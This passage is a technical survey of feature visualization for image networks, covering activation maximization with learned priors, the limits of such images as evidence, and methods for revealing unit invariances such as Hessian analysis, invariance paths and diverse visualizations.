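The second factor acts as a prior, an assumption, made independently of the network, about which images are likely. The resulting image reflects both what activates the unit and what the penalty favors, and the image alone does not show which features come from the unit and which from the penalty.

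### A learned image generator

In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the handmade penalties with a second network. This generator, G, turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. Its makers had trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations in one layer of a classifier, while another network tried to tell its output from real photographs. The search leaves the generator's weights fixed and adjusts only the code y, looking for the maximum of

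a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where a is the unit's activation. It can therefore only return images that the generator is able to draw.

The results were far more realistic than earlier ones. With penalties on pixels, the images for the bell pepper unit had shown scattered fragments of pepper, which suggested that the network might recognize local texture and ignore overall shape. With the generator, the images for many classes showed a single coherent object, and Nguyen and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had learned global structure. The choice of prior therefore affects what researchers conclude about the network as well as how the images look.

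They tested whether the structure came from the generator by training three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered images. The altered photographs had their quarters shuffled in the first classifier's training set, their color channels swapped in the second's, and were blurred in the third's. For units representing the altered classes, the same generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colors and washed-out detail respectively. The generator can therefore produce unnatural images when such images activate the unit.

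This rules out the simplest worry, but only for large changes across a whole class. Image quality also fell when the classifier's architecture differed from the one used to train the generator, and animal and human faces were poor even with the original architecture. A poor picture may therefore reflect a mismatch with the generator rather than a badly trained unit. The group chose their settings for image quality, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable it was. Görgün and colleagues still consider it a key drawback of generators that the two networks' contributions are hard to separate.

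Another way to separate them is to remove the penalty and change the network. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other, the robust one, to classify each photograph correctly even after the worst possible change of a limited size to its pixels. They then maximized units in the layer before the output, with no penalty. The ordinary network often gave meaningless images that resembled the starting image. The robust network gave recognizable features, and the same unit showed the same concept from different starting images, including photographs and random noise. Those concepts also appeared in the test photographs that activated the units most.

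Convolution alone was thus not enough to fulfill the 2009 prediction. Penalties, generators and robust training each made recognizable pictures possible for large images. With robust training, the pictures are recognizable because of the network itself, but they describe a robust network and may not apply to an ordinary one.

### How far such images can be trusted

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether recognizable visualizations are reliable. They first showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations show almost anything, including the Mona Lisa, while its behavior on photographs hardly changes. In one altered network, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An outside auditor therefore cannot rely on visualizations alone.

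Their second test used an unaltered network, Inception V1. For each class, they made a synthetic image with a widely used 2017 method and compared its activations in every layer with those of photographs of the class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and higher after that. A synthetic cat image therefore activates the cat unit, but mostly through different intermediate activations than a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images do not explain how networks process natural images. The finding is less of a problem for the 2009 report's narrower aim of finding something like a filter, because a filter need not resemble a possible input.

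They also proved that a unit's highest- and lowest-activating inputs, and its activations on those two inputs, do not determine its response to any other input. For neural networks in general, this information does not even show whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The proof is about guarantees that hold for every possible network, so people may still learn something about actual ones. In the experiments by Borowski's group, participants given synthetic images did well above chance.

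The theorem also depends on which inputs are allowed. It applies even to a linear unit with two or more pixels, because it lets pixels range from 0 to 1, so the best image sets each pixel to 1 or 0 and reflects only the signs of the weights. Under the 2009 constraint of a fixed norm, the preferred input of a first-layer unit is proportional to its weights, and the two extreme activations give the scale and the bias. The first layer can then be recovered completely, but this does not extend to higher layers.

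Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset images. In reply, *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from a photograph and penalizes images whose activations in an early layer differ from the photograph's. On a version of the same test, the network again processed conventional visualizations differently from natural images, but it processed the new images similarly to natural ones. On average, the new images resembled photographs of the class more closely than those photographs resembled one another. This result partly follows from the method's design, because the penalty keeps activations close to a photograph's. The method can also add features that the photograph lacks. For example, maximizing the school bus unit from a photograph of an iguana introduces bus-like details.

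Newer work relies even more on real images. In 2025, Görgün and colleagues generated images for ResNet-50's classes by matching the statistics that photographs produce inside the network. The network assigned 99.9% of these images to the intended class, but only 21.3% of those made with the 2017 method.

Zhou and colleagues draw samples instead of searching for a maximum. Their distribution is proportional to p(x)exp(βs(x)), where p(x) comes from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and β sets how strongly the activation s(x) counts. This has the same form as the 2009 method of sampling with a clamped unit, which draws from p(x) times the probability that the unit is on. In the 2009 method, p(x) comes from the DBN that contains the unit, whereas the diffusion model is trained separately from the network being studied.

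Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent image network. Each feature is a learned combination of units. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The method's samples averaged 2.92, and images from a recent form of activation maximization averaged 1.92. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images can still favor plausible-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

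## What one image of one unit leaves out: the 2010 follow-up and later tests

In their 2010 paper on pre-training, Erhan and colleagues used activation maximization to see what supervised fine-tuning changes in a network. They pre-trained a DBN on distorted digits and visualized the same units before and after 7.5 million fine-tuning updates. For the first layer they displayed the weights, and for the second and third layers they searched for inputs that maximized each unit's activation.

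The pictures looked almost the same, though the first layer changed least and the third most. The group took this as support for their view that pre-training lastingly constrains the weights. First-layer units seemed to detect strokes, second-layer units parts of digits, and third-layer units whole digits. A network trained without pre-training also had localized first-layer features, but its higher layers were harder to interpret and had little in common with those of the pre-trained network.

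The group made these comparisons by eye, and units with similar pictures may still behave differently. For example, fine-tuning could change a unit's response to thousands of digits without changing its preferred input. Erhan and colleagues acknowledged that a single image for each feature doesn't show the set of patterns that make the unit highly active or highly inactive.

### A grating at any phase

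A standard example of such a set comes from neuroscience. Some cells in the visual cortex, called simple cells, respond to a grating only if its stripes have the right width, orientation and phase (the position of the light stripes). Complex cells, which Hubel and Wiesel discovered in cats in the 1960s, need the right width and orientation but respond at any phase. This is an invariance, meaning that the response stays strong while the input changes in a particular way.

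A simple formula produces it. Let p and q be two gratings of norm 1 that differ only by a shift of a quarter of a cycle, so that p·q = 0. The unit's activation is

g(x) = (p·x)² + (q·x)².

A grating of norm 1 at phase φ is x = cos φ p + sin φ q, so its activation is cos²φ + sin²φ = 1 at every phase. The best inputs therefore form a ring, and opposite points on it are negatives of each other. Activation maximization returns one point on the ring. This image looks like the one for a linear unit whose filter is a grating, although the linear unit's response would change sign if light and dark were exchanged.

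Searches from different random starts would at least end at different phases here, which would reveal the invariance. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, explain why this method fails for more realistic units. A complex cell may combine several simple cells whose weights and preferred phases are slightly uneven. In their model of such a cell, the response stays above 80% of its maximum at every phase, but one phase produces a slightly stronger response than the rest.

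Suppose a unit's response to phase φ is 0.9 + 0.1 cos φ. The response has a single peak of 1.0 at phase 0, which gradient ascent will reach from almost any other phase, but it is still 0.8 at the opposite phase. If nine starts all led to the same image, as in the 2009 experiment, they would correctly suggest a single peak, but the image would not show how much the unit tolerates changes in phase. Agreement between starts is therefore poor evidence that a unit responds to only one pattern, even when its response has a single peak.

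### Reading invariance from curvature

In 2006, Berkes and Wiskott proposed a way to examine how a unit's activation changes near its maximum, for units whose activation is a quadratic function of the pixels. They looked for the directions in input space along which the activation changes least. In 2010, Le, Ngiam and colleagues extended the approach to other networks, as they explain in Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*.

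At the preferred input, the activation has no slope in any direction that keeps the norm constant. The first derivatives therefore can't distinguish one such direction from another, but the second derivatives can. Stanford's *Algorithm details for visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* gives the procedure:

1. Find the preferred input x⁺ among images of norm 1.
2. Compute the Hessian H at x⁺. This is the table of second derivatives of the activation g for every pair of pixels. Restrict it to directions at right angles to x⁺.
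3. Find the eigenvectors of the restricted table. The one with the largest eigenvalue is the most invariant direction, and the one with the smallest is the least invariant.
4. Move away from x⁺ through the images cos t x⁺ + sin t w, where w is the chosen direction, and stop when the activation drops below 70% of its maximum. The images along the way make a video.

The curvature of the activation at the start of this walk is

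wᵀHw − ∇g(x⁺)·x⁺,

where ∇g is the gradient. The second term is the same for every direction, so only the first affects the ranking. For the grating unit with x⁺ = p, the second term is 2. In the direction of q the first term is also 2, the curvature is zero, and the walk passes through every phase without any loss of activation. In a direction at right angles to both gratings the first term is 0. The activation then falls as cos²t and reaches 70% after about 33 degrees. A linear unit has no second derivatives, so its activation falls equally fast in all directions and the method finds no special invariance.

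Le's group applied the method to a one-layer network trained on small grayscale photographs. One unit's preferred input was a Gabor filter, as they expected. The unit's five most invariant directions included shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Along its least invariant direction, the filter's edges rotated opposite ways, which suggests that the unit was sensitive to whether edges were parallel. Units with random weights could also have grating-like preferred inputs, but their invariant directions were often messy, so examining these directions revealed a difference between trained and untrained units that the preferred input could miss.

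The method's weakness is that it chooses its directions from the unit's response very close to the peak. For the unit with response 0.9 + 0.1 cos φ, extrapolating from the curvature at the peak gives a response of about 0.51 at the opposite phase, but the true value is 0.8. The videos avoid this error because they use each image's actual activation, but each video stays on a single circle in input space. A stroke sliding across an image soon leaves any such circle because it keeps moving onto new pixels.

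Zeiler and Fergus made a similar objection in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), arguing that invariances in higher layers are too complex for a quadratic approximation. They instead found the training images that activate a feature map and projected each activation back to the pixels to show which structures in the image caused it.

### The 2010 follow-up

Erhan, Courville and Bengio published a follow-up report, *Understanding Representations Learned in Deep Architectures*, at the Université de Montréal in 2010. According to Tsai and Cox's *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks* (2015), the report proposed searching numerically for images farther from the preferred input, instead of estimating invariance locally from the Hessian.

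In the abstract of a talk on this line of work, Erhan described tools for visualizing the "invariance manifold" of units in upper layers. A manifold is a smooth surface that can curve, so it can follow changes that a straight direction can't. Erhan called the manifolds interpretable and said they allowed the group to compare pre-training strategies and illustrated several of its intuitions about why deep representations are useful. Erhan presented this as work in progress, and these judgments are qualitative, so they don't establish how much more invariant one network was than another.

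Tsai and Cox later developed a similar search that does give measurements. They say that one of the main differences from the 2010 report is a constraint that forces the search to leave the neighborhood of the peak. The constraint fixes the angle between the new image and the preferred input, and keeps the norm constant. At that angle, the search looks for the image that activates the unit most. Tsai and Cox repeat this at 18, 36, 54, 72 and 90 degrees, starting each search from the previous result, and call the sequence an invariance path. If they look for the lowest activation at each angle instead, they get a selectivity path, which shows the changes that reduce the unit's activation most.

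The baseline is a linear unit, whose activation depends only on the angle. Both paths therefore give cos δ, which is 0.81 of the maximum at 36 degrees, 0.31 at 72 and zero at 90. Invariance is the area between the first path's curve and this baseline, and selectivity is the corresponding area for the second path. The search needs only the unit's responses, not the network's gradients, because Tsai and Cox wanted a method that would also work on biological neurons.

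In *Characterizing Visual Representations within Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tsai and Cox (2016) applied the method to units from networks with random weights, 3,200 from networks with one convolutional layer and 3,200 from networks with two. In the one-layer networks, moving along the invariance path mostly changed the phase of a pattern. In the two-layer networks, it deformed shapes in more complicated ways. Invariance was nearly the same at both depths, but selectivity differed greatly. One-layer units had none beyond the linear baseline, while the activation of two-layer units dropped quickly along the selectivity path.

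Depth therefore made these units more discriminating without making them much more tolerant, which their preferred inputs alone would not have shown. But the networks were untrained and had at most two layers, so the result concerns what the architecture contributes. It is also hard to reconcile with the messy invariances that Le's group found in random units, though the architectures and search methods differed, and Tsai and Cox displayed examples from their best-performing networks.

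### Looking for images that differ

Cadena and colleagues approached the problem by searching for several images at once. They start with a batch of random images x₁, …, xₙ and use gradient ascent to maximize

Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ minᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where a is the unit's activation, P is the probability of an image under a model of natural images, and d is the distance between two images. The last term pushes apart the two most similar images in the batch. Using the average distance instead would allow half the images to crowd together at one phase of a grating and the other half at the opposite phase. The group tried a range of values for λ and kept the largest that left the average activation above a chosen share of the maximum.

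They first tested this on their slightly uneven complex cell, with a threshold of 80%. When they left out the distance term, four of the six images converged to the phase with the strongest response. When they included it, the six images spread evenly over all phases.

They then applied it to VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, with a threshold of 90%. In the fifth convolutional layer, the two closest images in a batch were between two and 100 times as far apart as with random starts alone. All 256 units tested in that layer were more invariant than units in a network with the same architecture but random weights, so training had produced much of the invariance.

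Some of these units detected textures. One responded to a dark grid on a brighter background whatever the lines' position or orientation, as long as the spacing was right. Others detected shapes. One responded only when there was a circular feature in the lower half of its patch, but the feature's color and size could vary. ResNet-50, trained on the same task, had far less phase invariance in the corresponding layers, so a unit's invariances can't be predicted from the training data alone.

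The size of the increase may be misleading, because if random starts lead to nearly identical images, the distance between them is close to zero, and even a modest difference is a large multiple of it. Cadena's group also chose the 90% threshold by looking at the results. But the images were visibly more varied than those from random starts, which shows that random starts can produce similar images and still miss invariance, in a trained network as well as in a model cell. This doesn't prove that the same thing happened in 2009, in smaller networks without convolution.

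*On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022) describes a similar case in a monkey's visual cortex. The researchers searched for one neuron's preferred image and found a reddish-pink round object. They then traced a closed loop of images around it that kept the response at 80% of the maximum. Along this loop, the object stayed round while its color went through every hue. Photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast also activated the neuron strongly. Someone who saw only the preferred image could easily have concluded that the neuron detected red objects. Only some of the loops in the study were this easy to interpret.

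A more recent method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, also works without gradients. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), it searches for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image while keeping the unit's activation nearly the same. The results depend on how the difference is measured. Maximizing the difference in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, while maximizing it in the activations of a middle or late layer changed texture or pose. Cadena's results also depend on this choice, because his method measures distance in the layer just below the unit. A set of diverse images therefore shows only some of the changes a unit tolerates.

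The researchers ran the search from ten random seeds for each hidden-layer unit. They compared the results with the unit's preferred input to find which part of the image mattered and how that part could change. Some runs did not converge, but even these often produced images that activated the unit strongly compared with ImageNet photographs.

### Units or directions

All these methods still examine one unit at a time. One can just as well study a weighted sum of a whole layer's outputs, h,

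v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + …

The weights v define a direction in the space of the layer's outputs. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Activation maximization works for any direction, because the gradient of a weighted sum of the units' activations is the same weighted sum of their gradients. The activation of a unit in the next layer is already such a weighted sum, plus a bias.

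Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, including Erhan, questioned whether single units are special in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that the network had not trained on, picked out those that most activated a given unit, and did the same for random directions in the same layer. The images for a random direction seemed to share a recognizable property as often as the images for a unit, both in a digit network and in one trained on ImageNet. They concluded that the information lies in the space of a whole layer's activations, and that individual units are no better a guide to it than random directions.

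This was a judgment by eye, based on the few images at the top of each ranking. There is also reason to expect units to be special, because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so the network does not treat all directions alike. *Network Dissection* (2017), by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, scored how well the image regions that activate a unit match regions that people had labeled with concepts such as "dog" or "grass". Random combinations of units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves. Units were more interpretable than random directions by this measure, although some other set of directions could be better still.

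To test what a whole layer preserves, Tsai and Cox searched for images that reproduce all of a layer's responses to a photograph of a face, and measured how closely these images resembled the photograph. Across their 100 two-layer networks, this resemblance correlated with accuracy at judging whether two photographs showed the same person (0.64). It predicted accuracy better than the invariance of the layer as a whole did (−0.31). A layer that tolerates more changes may also discard details that distinguish one face from another.

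Some current work visualizes learned directions instead of units, as Zhou and colleagues did with DINOv3 features. A layer has a fixed number of units but infinitely many directions, so this approach needs a separate method for choosing which ones to visualize, and the images depend on that choice too.
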